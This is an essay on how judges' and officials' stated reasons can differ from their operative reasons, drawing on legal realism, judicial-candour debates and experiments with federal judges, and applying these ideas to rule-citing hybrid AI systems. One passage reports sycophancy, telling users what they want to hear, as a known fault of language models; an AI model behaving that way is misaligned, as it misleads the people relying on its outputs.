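# Judges' written reasons, legal realism and what they teach about AI systems that cite rules

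## Stated reasons, operative reasons and AI systems that cite rules

Judges, government offices and employers usually give a reason when they decide against someone. The *stated reason* is the ground they give for the decision, and the *operative reason* is the consideration that in fact produced it. Lawyers have long known that the two can differ. Legal realism, an American movement of the 1920s and 1930s, held that legal rules alone do not explain how judges decide. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) repeats the charge that judgments are only a judge's policy preferences presented as law. American courts and legislatures have worked out several ways of handling reasons they cannot simply trust. Some AI systems now name a written rule as the reason for an output, which raises the question of which of these legal methods would work on them.

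### A claim refused under rule 4

Suppose a county pays a heating allowance, and rule 4 limits it to people who are "ordinarily resident" in the county. A woman applies. She rents a flat there, but she spent five of the past twelve months in another county, looking after her mother. An official reads her file and sends her a letter refusing the claim under rule 4.

The stated reason is that she is not ordinarily resident, and that may also be the operative reason. But suppose the official had seen several fraudulent claims from her building and became suspicious on seeing her address. If she had lived two streets away, the official would not have objected to the same five months. Then her address is the operative reason, even though the letter cites ordinary residence.

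If the official knew this and wrote "rule 4" to hide it, the stated reason is a *pretext*. If the official refused her because of the address, gave no reason, and looked for a rule only after she complained, rule 4 is a *post hoc reason*, one that a decision-maker first offers after the decision.

A year later the county gives the work to a *hybrid AI system*, which combines written rules with components that learned their behaviour from data. The woman applies again on the same facts and receives the same letter. No one at the county lied to her or looked at her file. It is still unclear whether the system refused her because of rule 4.

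### Four ways a stated reason can fail

The official in the rule 4 case may not know what drove the decision, and may sincerely believe that the five months' absence settled it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), citing work by Nisbett and Wilson from 1977, describes humans as "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterwards. Cross-examination would not help in that case, because the official would honestly give the wrong reason. A test that does not depend on the official's own account can help. An investigator could resubmit the same file with a different address, or check which other people who were away for five months got the allowance.

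Hiding the reason is a different problem, because the official knows the real reason and withholds it. American employment law has a test for this. Under the Supreme Court's 1981 formula, quoted in a later opinion in the vLex database, the employee must prove that the employer's stated reasons "were not its true reasons, but were a pretext for discrimination". USLegal's *Pretext Law and Legal Definition* lists the kinds of evidence that can prove pretext: statistics, comparison with people in a similar position, remarks that show bias, or a reason that is plainly false.

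The employment test is a test for dishonesty. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2002) reported a case in which a federal appeals court ruled against a man named Franzoni, whose employer had dismissed him for misrepresenting his medical condition. The court reasoned that pretext requires more than a mistaken or foolish decision, and that an employer who "honestly believed" the reason has not committed it. By that standard, an official who sincerely but wrongly attributes the decision to rule 4 has not committed pretext, and the woman would need some other remedy.

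A post hoc reason can be a good one, and perhaps the woman really does fail rule 4. But nobody used rule 4 to decide, and a competent lawyer given a few weeks can find a ground in the rulebook for almost any decision. Reviewers therefore hold the official to the ground given at the time and discount later ones. The administrative-law scholar Paul Daly argues in *The Reasons for Reasons* that this also improves the original decision, because officials who know that late reasons will count for little have an incentive to go through the possible grounds before they decide.

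The rule itself can also leave the outcome open. "Ordinarily resident" might or might not cover a woman who is away for five months with her mother. Two honest officials could reach opposite results on the same file and both cite rule 4. Both citations would be sincere and prompt, but neither would explain the outcome, because something other than the rule determined whether each official granted or refused. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, quoted in *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), observed that a reason is typically a rule or principle broader than the decision it supports. That breadth leaves room for both answers. The written principles that AI developers use can be looser still. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to build law into AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) complain that the guidance on a principle like "uphold fairness"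 amounts to a few short scenarios.

When a rule fits either outcome, the remedy is to demand the missing step between the rule and the decision. "An absence of more than four months ends ordinary residence" would explain the refusal where "rule 4" does not. It would also commit the county, at least on the face of it, to refusing the next person who is away for five months. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, Schauer thought of reasons as commitments of this kind. An outsider can check whether the county keeps such a commitment.

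These failures can occur together. An official who knowingly decided because of the address, then looked up rule 4 during the appeal, has offered a reason that is both post hoc and a pretext. But a remedy for one failure can leave another untouched. Requiring officials to write their reasons on the day of the decision would prevent late reasons, but wouldn't stop officials from misreading their own minds. Resubmitting the file with a new address would reveal the address's effect, but not whether the official was lying or unaware of it.

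### Agencies, courts and juries

The county office is an *administrative agency*, a government body that runs a programme or regulates an activity under powers given to it by a legislature. The Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits in the United States, is a very large one. Agencies write general rules and also decide individual claims, and American law often requires them to explain themselves, an obligation called a *duty to give reasons*. Under a federal regulation, the Social Security Administration's *Notice of the initial determination* (2007), claimants receive a written notice that explains "in simple and clear language" what the agency has decided and why. When the agency turns down a disability claim, the notice must also discuss the evidence. The agency's manual applies this requirement to decisions from July 1981 onwards.

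The U.S. Code imposes a heavier duty in formal hearings, where the agency must give findings and conclusions, and "the reasons or basis therefor", on every material issue of fact, law or discretion. An official under that duty could not just cite "rule 4" and would have to supply the missing step about absences. But the Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* explains that the formal procedure applies mainly where a statute calls for it.

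*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned people whose existing benefits New York City wanted to stop, not new claimants, but the U.S. Supreme Court's justification for requiring reasons bears directly on the rule 4 case. If a caseworker thought a recipient was ineligible and a supervisor agreed, the supervisor wrote to the recipient with the reasons, and the recipient could ask a higher official to review the record. Only after the payments stopped could the recipient have a full hearing before an independent state officer and then go to court. The Supreme Court held that recipients must have a chance to speak at a hearing before the payments stop, and that the decision must rest solely on the legal rules and the evidence from that hearing. To show that it does, the official "should state the reasons for his determination and indicate the evidence he relied on". The Court thus treated the stated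 reason as evidence of the operative one. It is good evidence only so far as the official knows the operative reason and tells the truth about it.

*Judicial review* is a court's examination of whether an agency acted lawfully. In American administrative law, the outcome can depend on the reasons the agency gave, as Kolt and colleagues note. If a court finds the decision or its explanation inadequate, it can order a *remand*, which sends the decision back to the agency to make or explain again. In *Roelofs v. Secretary of the Air Force* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a serviceman's discharge back to the Air Force and required it to give him a statement of its reasons if it denied him an honourable discharge.

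A remand does not guarantee a different result. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court said that an agency whose grounds prove inadequate can either explain more fully what it was thinking at the time or make a new decision. It cannot present new grounds as an elaboration of the old ones.

Judges also explain their own rulings, in *judicial opinions*, which are distinct from judgments, the orders themselves. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Writing Manual, Second Edition*, a handbook for American judges, judges use opinions to give the parties the result and the reasons for it and to announce the law to everyone else, and writing them disciplines the judge's own thinking. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) points out that publication also lets the public and higher courts assess the quality of a decision. An opinion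 could do all of this without recording what first inclined the judge to one side.

Many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons, or with none at all, according to Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*. A judge can usually rule on a request for a hearing with little explanation, but has to explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two justifications for not requiring this explanation. Jurors who had to answer to the public might favour popular but legally wrong verdicts, and challenges to their reasoning would bog down the courts and weaken confidence in trials.

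Doshi-Velez and colleagues also argue that AI systems need no such protection, because they feel no social pressure and their designers can have them store every input and intermediate step exactly. That view was reasonable in 2017 for models that score loans, but language models have complicated it. Kolt and colleagues list sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the known faults of current systems, and they judge that the available methods for explaining a system's outputs are often unreliable. Someone with a complete log of a computation can therefore still be unable to tell why the system produced its output.

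### Inside a hybrid AI system

The county's system starts with a learned component, which its developers trained on several years of past files. This component assigns labels to the woman's application, including "not ordinarily resident", with a probability of 0.62. The labels go to the *rule layer*, the part of the system that holds the written rules. The rule layer treats any label with a probability above 0.5 as settled, so it selects rule 4. The system then produces an output, "refuse", and a citation, "rule 4", and a template turns both into a letter. A *rule-citing AI* is any AI system that, like this one, names a rule as the reason for its output.

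If we run the application again with only the address changed, the probability drops to 0.41 and the system grants the claim. The rule layer made no mistake on either run. Rule 4 excludes people who are not ordinarily resident, and the first run labelled her that way. But the address changed the label, perhaps because officials had refused many people from her building in the past, and the citation doesn't show this. Because the rules are exact and anyone can read them, readers may be tempted to accept the citation as the full reason for the decision.

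Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a way to state the fault precisely. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that takes the same application $x$ as the system and makes its own prediction, $\tilde{y}$. The explanation is faithful if $\tilde{y}$ equals the system's output, $\hat{y}$, for this application and for slightly different ones. "Refuse anyone who was away for five months" predicts a refusal at both addresses, but the system refuses at only one, so the explanation is unfaithful. A tester can establish this without examining the system's internals.

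This kind of test has practical limits. Deleting the address from the form might not help, since AI systems can infer a person's age or gender from shopping records and could presumably identify a building from a utility bill. Some factors are also hard to change in isolation. To test a face-recognition system for gender, for example, the tester needs a second face that differs only in gender. AI systems also keep no record of their decisions unless someone designs them to, so a county that stored nothing cannot rerun the claim as it stood when it was decided.

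Even good records in a real benefits office don't establish the true ground of every past decision. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) avoids this problem by using artificial decisions whose rationale the researchers already knew, so that they could compare it with what a model had learned. The decisions are based on a fictional law, borrowed from earlier studies, that sets six conditions for a welfare benefit for elderly people.

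The county's system applies the rule before it reaches the outcome. A developer can also build a system that does the reverse, in which one learned component outputs "refuse" directly and another then searches the rulebook for the provision that fits best. Every citation from that system is a post hoc reason, even if it appears in the same second as the refusal, so a reviewer who checked only the date on the letter would miss it. The order is less clear in language models, since some can consult written policies while they work towards an answer.

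In *Adams v. Harris*, a 1981 case archived on OpenJurist, a federal court described how the Social Security Administration assembled its refusal notices from various combinations of about 17 stock paragraphs. A claimant could not tell from the notice whether an official had decided for the reasons it gave or had picked the paragraphs afterwards as the closest fit.

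## Hutcheson's hunch and the realist claim about judicial opinions

Joseph Hutcheson had been a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven years when he published *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), which describes how he decided cases. He recalled that as a very young lawyer he had thought judges used logic to match facts to precedents. When an older judge said at the end of a difficult trial that he would think the case over and wait for his hunch, Hutcheson took it for a poor joke. By 1929 he was waiting for hunches himself, and he told his fellow judges that they did too.

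Hutcheson decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. In a difficult case he went through all the material, thought about it and waited for "the feeling, the hunch". He was describing only how he reached the judgment. The opinion came afterwards, and he called it the "apologia" for the decision.

One of Hutcheson's examples is a patent trial in which one side claimed that a device was an invention of the highest order and the other that it was only a mechanical advance. Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would read everything and then give his mind a chance to "hunch it out". He found that the device was an invention and that the patent had been infringed, and he wrote his opinion to support the hunch. By his account, the lawyer who believed in hunches was happy with the result, the lawyer who didn't was happy with the reasoning, and both sides accepted the decision.

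Hutcheson also relied on hunches in ship-collision cases, where each crew swears to its own ship's version of events. He would replay the collision in his mind, placing everyone where their own testimony put them, until he found an arrangement that worked. In those cases he used the hunch to decide what had happened rather than what the law was.

Hutcheson thought that good judges ought to decide close cases by hunch, so he was not confessing to misconduct. But he also wrote that once the judge has decided, the way to the decision "becomes wholly lost to view". If so, his account of how he decided is partly a reconstruction, and it is only one judge's account. It is somewhat more credible because he expected no thanks for it, and joked that his colleagues might stone him in the street.

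### From one judge's report to a general claim

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the U.S. Supreme Court, had laid the groundwork in "The Path of the Law", an 1897 address that defined law as predictions of what courts will in fact do. He also called it a fallacy to think that logic alone drives the law's development, as Covell (2000) recounts in *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors*. Holmes added that a judgment about competing policies, often an unconscious one, lies behind the logical form of a decision. Hutcheson and Frank both quoted a line from Holmes's 1905 dissent in *Lochner v. New York*: "General propositions do not decide concrete cases." But Holmes did not describe step by step how a judge gets from hearing a case to writing an opinion.

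Max Radin, a law professor, described how judges decide cases in a 1925 article that Hutcheson summarised with approval. On Radin's account, the judge hears the case, decides which way it ought to go, and then looks for a legal category that fits. What seems right to the judge depends on training, experience and general outlook. Radin thought the hard part was stating the reasons so that they would be accepted.

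Jerome Frank, a lawyer who became a federal appeals judge in 1941, extended the claim to all judges. In *Law and the Modern Mind*, Frank (1930) drew on psychology to argue that people usually begin with a vague conclusion and then look for premises to support it, and he saw no reason why judges should be different. He quoted a letter by Chancellor Kent, a celebrated American judge of a century earlier. Kent wrote that he first mastered the facts and saw "where justice lay", and only then searched the legal authorities. Technical rules occasionally got in his way, he wrote, but he almost always found principles that suited his view.

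Frank also had evidence that did not depend on judges' memories. Suppose a drunk driver speeds, runs someone over and injures him severely. Courts in several states, including Iowa, refused to treat this as assault with intent to kill unless the driver had actually meant to kill. Courts in other states, including Georgia, held that reckless disregard for life amounted to intent. In their opinions, the courts disagreed about what intent means. Professor Tulin, whose study Frank relied on, compared the penalties. Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was far lower than Iowa's, so a Georgia court could punish the driver severely only by convicting him of assault. Drivers received roughly the same punishment in both states.

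Tulin's comparison is better evidence than Kent's letter because anyone can check it against the statutes and cases. It suggests that the judges based their decisions on the size of the penalty and gave the definition of intent as their reason. It can't show what any single Georgia judge was thinking, and a judge may have sincerely believed that recklessness is a form of intent.

Frank's other figures come from the New York City magistrates' courts between 1914 and 1916. One magistrate discharged only one of 546 defendants charged with intoxication, while another found 531 of 673 not guilty. Unless these two saw very different defendants, the outcome depended heavily on who heard the case. But the figures cover verdicts, not written reasons, so they support only part of what Frank wanted to prove.

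### The three premises

The realist claim about opinions rests on three premises: the legal materials often support more than one result, judges respond first to the facts of the case and their sense of what would be fair, and they then write the opinion to justify the result.

The best-known support for the first premise comes from Karl Llewellyn, the Columbia law professor who did most to define the realist movement. Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, collected the *canons of construction*, the standard maxims that lawyers cite when they argue about what a statute means. He printed them in two columns headed "Thrust" and "Parry", and found that almost every canon had an opposite. Three of his pairs, slightly simplified, are these:

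| Thrust | Parry |
|---|---|
| A statute cannot go beyond its text. | Courts may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. |
| Courts do not extend statutes that depart from the common law, the law that judges have built up case by case. | Courts read such statutes liberally if they are remedial. |
| A statute that creates a new penalty or liability does not reach back to past events. | A remedial statute may reach back if that promotes justice. |

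The first pair alone can support either answer to the heating claim. An official who sticks to the text of rule 4 can refuse the woman because of her five months away. An official who looks to the rule's purpose can grant her claim because the county meant to help people heat their homes and the flat is her only home.

A lawyer could read the second and third pairs as rules with exceptions, because their parries apply only to remedial statutes, meaning those that correct a wrong or fill a gap in the law. Some conflict remains even then, because a court still has to decide whether the statute is remedial, and many statutes can be described either way.

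Llewellyn found the same freedom in how courts treat earlier cases. A court can confine a precedent to what was strictly necessary for its result, or apply the precedent's reasoning to plainly different facts. He counted 26 distinct ways of treating precedent in one day's opinions from a good state court, and he regarded all of them as legitimate. He wrote that a disputed point of law has "two, three, or ten" available correct answers.

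The realists' evidence for the second premise was mostly the reports of judges like Hutcheson and Kent, plus comparisons like Tulin's. The philosopher Brian Leiter, who reconstructed the realists' position from the 1990s onwards, treats this premise as their core claim. On his account, the facts that influence a decision need not be the ones the legal rules pick out. For example, the woman's reason for being away might sway an official even if rule 4 counts only months.

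A trial judge has to choose which witnesses to believe, and Frank thought that judges often decide the facts and the law together in a single hunch, rather than settling the facts first and then applying the law. A judge who feels that the plaintiff should win may therefore report, in good faith, a version of the facts on which the rule plainly favours the plaintiff. The legal reasoning in such an opinion can be faultless, and an appeals court, working from a transcript, will seldom detect that the hunch shaped the facts.

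The third premise depends on the first. If the law allowed only one result, a hunch for any other result would fail, and the opinion would contain the reason that settled the case. When the law allows two results, a judge can write a sound opinion for either, so the opinion's soundness is no evidence of why the judge chose that side. The stated reason may still be the real one, but a reader can't establish that from the opinion alone.

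### How much work do rules do?

It is hard to find a leading realist who kept to the strong reading of legal realism for a whole book. On that reading, judges decide without rules and cite them afterwards to justify the decision. Frank encouraged this reading when he wrote that "concrete human beings and not abstract rules make the law". But he conceded in a footnote to the same chapter that rules help judges check their hunches and also suggest hunches in the first place. In a preface for the 1949 printing, he denied ever having held that courts are free to ignore precedents and statutes when nobody disputes the facts. Hutcheson wrote that a judge sometimes "must almost invent a category" but can never quite do it, because a new category has to fit among the existing ones.

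Leiter and the later Llewellyn defend a more moderate reading, in which rules leave the outcome open mainly in contested appellate cases. Most disputes never reach an appellate court, partly because people seldom pay for an appeal when the law is clearly against them. Anyone who studies only appellate opinions therefore sees an unusually high share of cases in which the rules did not settle the outcome.

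Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, took a similar view in *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921). He admitted that considerations of social welfare and standards of justice and morals are all part of the "strange compound" that courts produce. But he thought that a judge's power to innovate was small compared with the mass of rules that confine it. According to *Cardozo's Philosophy of Law*, he believed that judges were creative in only about ten per cent of the cases before an appellate court, though this was an experienced judge's impression rather than a count.

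Llewellyn wrote that in about six appeals out of ten, the court feels the sense of the situation so clearly that the authorities then seem to fall into place almost automatically. On that description, the hunch comes first even in easy cases and the rules are consistent with it, so his estimate doesn't show that rules settle most appeals. Better evidence for the moderate reading is his remark that a court sometimes has to conclude that the law will not allow the sensible result. If a judge wants one outcome but rules for the other because of a statute, the statute has constrained the decision.

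Frank had a different objection to the moderate reading. He agreed that able lawyers can usually predict the outcome of an appeal, or of a trial in which the parties agree on the facts. But in most trials the parties dispute the facts, and no refinement of the rules can help a lawyer predict which witness an unknown judge will believe. On this view, Llewellyn and his critics both overestimated legal certainty because they studied the upper courts.

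### Wasserstrom, Hart and the steadying factors

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that the realists had confused how a judge reaches a decision with how the judge justifies it. A chemist can hit on a compound by luck and still prove by experiment that it works. Similarly, a judge's hunch can lead to a decision that the law fully supports.

This is right, and it means that Hutcheson's patent ruling may have been good law. But it only addresses whether the decision was legally correct. The woman who lost her heating allowance may also want to know whether her address was the reason, and she can't learn that from a valid argument under rule 4. The comparison with science is also weakest in the cases the realists cared about. An experiment can show that a compound doesn't work, but in a contested appeal a competent judge may be able to justify either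 result.

Still, having to justify a decision can change it. Frank himself thought that people who find no acceptable argument for a conclusion will drop it, unless they are "arbitrary or mad". Oldfather (2008) explains in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* that American judges say an opinion "won't write" when a result that seemed right proves impossible to defend on paper. Experiments can test how often writing has this effect. When it does, a rule has blocked a result even though the rule did not produce the hunch.

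The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held that an intuitive decision can still be governed by a rule. A driver who stops at a red light doesn't normally recite the traffic code first. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that people follow a rule if they are disposed to justify their conduct by it when challenged, and if they treat it as a standard in other cases, for themselves and for everyone else. By this test, an experienced judge's hunch can be an application of the law that happens too quickly for the judge to notice. Hutcheson attributed the lawyer's intuition to a "trained and cultivated imagination", and *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) likewise treats intuition as a skill that guides a person's attention.

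Hart's argument shows that a judge's having a hunch doesn't mean the rule had no effect on the decision. It also makes it possible to test whether someone is following a rule, because doing so produces a pattern across cases. An official who treats every five-month absence alike is following something like rule 4, even if he never thinks of its wording. But Hart's argument cannot show whether the official behind any particular letter was doing so. Hart also accepted that in some cases it is uncertain how a rule applies and judges must choose, so an intuitive decision in those cases can't just be a quick application of the rule.

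Llewellyn, himself a realist, answered the strong reading in his last major book, *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He listed fourteen "steadying factors" that make the decisions of American appellate courts fairly regular. They include shared legal training, legal doctrine, a record of the evidence that the appeals court cannot reopen, argument by opposing lawyers and decision by a group. Covell reads the book as a substantial retreat from the scepticism of the 1930s, when Llewellyn had distinguished the "paper rules" in law books from the "real rules" that describe what courts do.

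The factors explain how judges with different temperaments could reach similar results. But legal doctrine can steady a judge only if the judge regards it as binding. Cotter takes up this difficulty in *The Steadying Effect of Law-Conditioned Officials*. Llewellyn's answer was that legal education and practice teach judges to accept the limits that rules set. This is plausible, but training can also give all the judges on a court the same unspoken preferences. Consistent results also don't show that judges report their reasons accurately. The Georgia courts were consistent enough for Tulin to find the pattern, yet their opinions discussed intent while the penalties explained the results.

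### Do judges have to mean what they write?

Most writers on judicial candour deny that judges may offer any argument that works, even if an opinion can justify a decision without reporting what led to it. David Shapiro, in "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987), argued that constitutions, statutes and precedents would restrain judges very little if judges could believe one thing about them and write another. But he defined the duty of candour narrowly, saying that the problem arises only when a judge writes or supports a statement that the judge does not believe.

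Micah Schwartzman defended a similar duty in "Judicial Sincerity" (2008). He argued that because courts use force against people, judges owe those people a public justification that the judges themselves accept. An opinion can meet this standard even if none of its reasons played a part in the original choice. Hutcheson could therefore have satisfied the duty in the patent case, provided that he believed the reasons he found after the hunch.

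A few scholars would allow judges to be less than sincere. Fallon, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, cites Michael Wells, who argues that judges should sometimes put public acceptance of a decision ahead of candour, and Nicholas Zeppos, who thinks a strict duty of candour would prevent courts from doing some of their work in interpreting statutes. Under these proposals, however, a reader could not tell which opinions contain the permitted deception.

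Scott Altman raised a subtler problem in "Beyond Candor" (1990). He asked whether judges should look hard for their own hidden motives, as Frank had urged, but he did not defend lying. Frank had hoped that judges would one day annotate their opinions with the experiences that swayed them. Altman worried that believing the law binds them may make judges follow it more closely, even if they overestimate how far it binds them. A judge who discovered in himself all the influences on Frank's list might conclude that the rules had never mattered much and start to take them less seriously.

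Whether Altman is right depends on psychological facts that neither he nor Frank could establish by argument. The drawback of his proposal is that a judge who avoids introspection will write honest opinions that sometimes misstate what led to the decision, and penalties for dishonesty will not correct those errors.

Fallon tries to settle how much candour judges owe by separating an *obligation* from an *ideal*. Judges are obliged to advance only arguments they believe are valid, to avoid deliberately misleading readers, and to try to make clear how they could think their reasons sufficient. The ideal also includes a searching examination of the arguments and disclosure of the moral and policy judgments that moved the judge. Judges who fall short of the ideal could have done better, but they have not committed a serious breach.

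Fallon tests the distinction on a judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because *Marbury v. Madison*, a famous constitutional precedent, requires it. The judge sincerely believes this, but informed readers can't see what *Marbury* has to do with the case. The judge may even have thought the arguments almost evenly balanced and picked *Marbury* from several plausible grounds. Fallon observes that the Supreme Court does something similar when the Justices follow the Constitution's plain words in one case and precedent in the next, without explaining the switch. He once thought this violated a duty of candour, but he now thinks it normally doesn't, even where the judges leave out "outcome-dispositive aspects of their actual thinking".

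## What judges wrote when experimenters changed the case

Hutcheson and Kent could describe their hunches, but neither could know how he would have decided if one fact had been different. An experimenter can test this for a group of judges by changing one fact in a case, much as a tester resubmits the heating claim with a new address. Each judge reads only one version, since a judge who saw both would notice the change. If the two groups decide differently and none of the judges mentions the altered fact, some of their stated reasons are incomplete.

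In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn ran this experiment with 32 US federal judges. Each judge spent about 55 minutes on a fictitious appeal, closely based on a real case, from the international tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia.

### One appeal, two generals

The defendant was the most senior officer in the army of a country bordering Bosnia. During the Bosnian war he supplied an armed group with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing it was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years. His appeal raised one legal question, whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes or whether it was enough that he knew of them and his help had a substantial effect. The prosecution conceded that he had not specifically directed his help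 at the crimes, so the answer would settle the appeal.

Each judge read about one of two defendants, who differed in ways that don't affect what aiding and abetting means. Seventeen judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers conveyed his deep regret at the bloodshed. The other fifteen read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired the United Serbia Party. He told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died.

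Each judge also received one of two precedents from the same appeals chamber. *Vasiljević* described aiding and abetting as acts specifically directed at a crime, which helped the defendant. *Šainović* rejected that requirement, which helped the prosecution. A competent lawyer could argue against applying either one. The *Vasiljević* court had used that description only while defining a different kind of liability, and the defendant in *Šainović* had served in the same army as the killers. Even so, the law professors Spamann and Klöhn surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

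They were wrong. Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* lists every judge's vote, and the table counts the votes to uphold the conviction.

| | *Vasiljević* (helps the defendant) | *Šainović* (helps the prosecution) | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both defendants | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 |

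The defendants' rates differ by about 45 percentage points. Spamann and Klöhn calculate that a gap at least that large would have a chance of under one per cent if the defendant made no difference. The precedent had no detectable effect, and the small difference in the table is in the opposite direction to the one the precedent would predict.

With so few judges, one vote can move a cell's rate by up to 17 points. Spamann and Klöhn also mark three of the votes to reverse as apparent slips, because the judges' written reasons argue for conviction. If those three are counted as votes to uphold, 9 of 17 judges voted to uphold in Horvat's case and 14 of 15 in Vuković's, which narrows the gap to about 40 points. The gap is still very large, but I wouldn't rely on its exact size.

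### What the judges put in their reasons

Spamann and Klöhn report that the written reasons did not mention the defendants' characteristics, which is almost true. One judge who voted to uphold Horvat's conviction did mention his remorse, writing that Horvat had done nothing at the time to restrain the killing, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". No judge mentioned Vuković's remark about Serbia's enemies.

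Twenty judges discussed the precedent, and ten of them followed it. Their treatment of it varied with the defendant. When Vuković was the defendant and *Šainović* favoured conviction, all five judges who discussed the precedent followed it, and one called it "persuasive and authoritative". When *Vasiljević* favoured acquitting him, five of the six who discussed it declined to follow it. Some of them said that the defence had taken the passage out of context, or that it was *dicta* (remarks that were not necessary to a court's decision and do not bind later courts). When Horvat was the defendant, the judges who discussed *Šainović* split three to three on whether to follow it.

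These counts are far too small to prove anything on their own, but they fit Llewellyn's observation that a court has many legitimate ways to treat a precedent. Calling the passage in *Vasiljević* dicta is a respectable argument, so a reader who saw only that judge's paragraph would have no reason to suspect that the defendant's character had influenced the decision.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone lied. Spamann told the judges in his invitation that he was studying legal reasoning and the role of legal materials in it, which may have encouraged them to write about precedent and little else. He asked for a brief summary, and several judges complained about the time limit. One wrote that with normal time the outcome "could have been completely different". No real defendant faced prison, and no higher court would read the result. All the judges had to write reasons, so the experiment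 can't show whether writing them made the gap smaller.

It is also unclear which difference the judges were reacting to, because Horvat and Vuković differ in nationality, remorse and later career all at once. Some judges may have taken Vuković's remark as evidence of what he had wanted during the war, which would bear on his guilt, rather than simply disliking him. If that inference influenced them, they did not mention it in their written reasons.

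A gap between groups also doesn't identify which judges the defendant influenced. Of the fifteen judges who read about Vuković, thirteen voted to uphold. If the fifteen had read about Horvat instead, about six would have done so, going by Horvat's 41 per cent. So roughly seven of the thirteen votes depended on which general the judge read about, assuming that the switch would have moved nobody the other way. The other six judges would have voted the same for either man, and their paragraphs may be accurate. A reader can't tell from the thirteen explanations which judges were influenced and which were not.

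### How an honest judge could write such an opinion

Dan Simon, a legal scholar who studies the psychology of judging, has an explanation that doesn't require judges to be dishonest. On his *coherence account*, as a person facing a hard decision begins to lean one way, the arguments for that side seem stronger and those against it weaker. This makes the person lean further, which changes how strong the arguments seem again, until nearly everything appears to favour one side.

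Suppose a judge reads Vuković's remark and begins to lean slightly towards conviction, but still sees *Vasiljević* as a serious obstacle. Half an hour later, he sincerely writes that it is dicta. On Hutcheson's description, the judge has a hunch first and then finds reasons for it. On the coherence account, the conclusion and the reasons develop together, so even a judge who wrote down each reason as it occurred to him could write a misleading opinion.

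Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, argues that the dominant style of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning. He regards the violations as natural by-products of the mental processes that let people make complex decisions. If he is right, telling judges to be more honest won't help much, because the distortion happens before they report their reasons.

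The war-crimes appeal modestly supports the account, which predicts that judges will feel sure even when the arguments are fairly balanced. Of the 29 judges who gave reasons, only one called the case close, although a second described the legal question as open. One judge who reversed Horvat's conviction wrote that the contrast with the facts of *Vasiljević* "could not be more striking". But judges also write confidently because they want to persuade, and a paragraph written at the end can't show whether the judge's view of the precedent changed while working on the case.

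### Later experiments with judges

The most important check on the 2016 result did not support it. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case and 50 minutes to decide it. They registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards. They varied the applicable law, whether that law was a firm rule or a looser standard, and which party was sympathetic. This time sympathy had no visible effect, and they found at best weak evidence that the law mattered.

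One possible explanation is that a car accident arouses milder feelings than a massacre. Another is that the 2016 sample exaggerated the effect, as small samples with striking results often do. Either way, it would be wrong to cite the 45-point gap as the usual influence of sympathy on American judges.

The weak effect of law is a more consistent finding. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries an international criminal appeal, varied the strength of the precedents, and found no precedent effects. But the judges' written reasons differed by country, so what a judge writes may depend partly on what judges in that country customarily write.

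The American judges wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2018) reported an especially clear mismatch in the opposite direction among Chinese judges. Precedent seemed to have a significant influence on these judges' decisions, but they rarely mentioned it in their reasons. They spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes and typically read the cases first. The finding is uncertain because the seven-country study also included Chinese judges and found no precedent effects.

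Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, warn against concluding that, if the law had little effect, something improper must have decided these cases. When an experiment leaves most of the variation among judges unexplained, that variation could come from the law or from something else. Judges can disagree without hidden motives, as the two honest officials applying rule 4 did.

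### Party and prose in the circuit courts

Researchers can't rerun real appeals with a different defendant. But the federal circuit courts, the appeals courts just below the Supreme Court, assign cases to judges more or less at random, so Democratic and Republican judges see similar cases on average. Lu and Chen (2025), in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, used this to study 318,474 opinions from 1891 to 2013.

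Lu and Chen trained machine-learning models to predict a judge's party. One set of models used the first 512 words of each opinion, after software had replaced the names and places. The other used the earlier circuit decisions that the opinion cited. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Predictions from the text always scored above 0.5 and rose towards 0.8 after 1950. Predictions from citations scored lower, though still above chance. When Lu and Chen shuffled the party labels at random and retrained the models, the scores fell to about 0.5, as expected.

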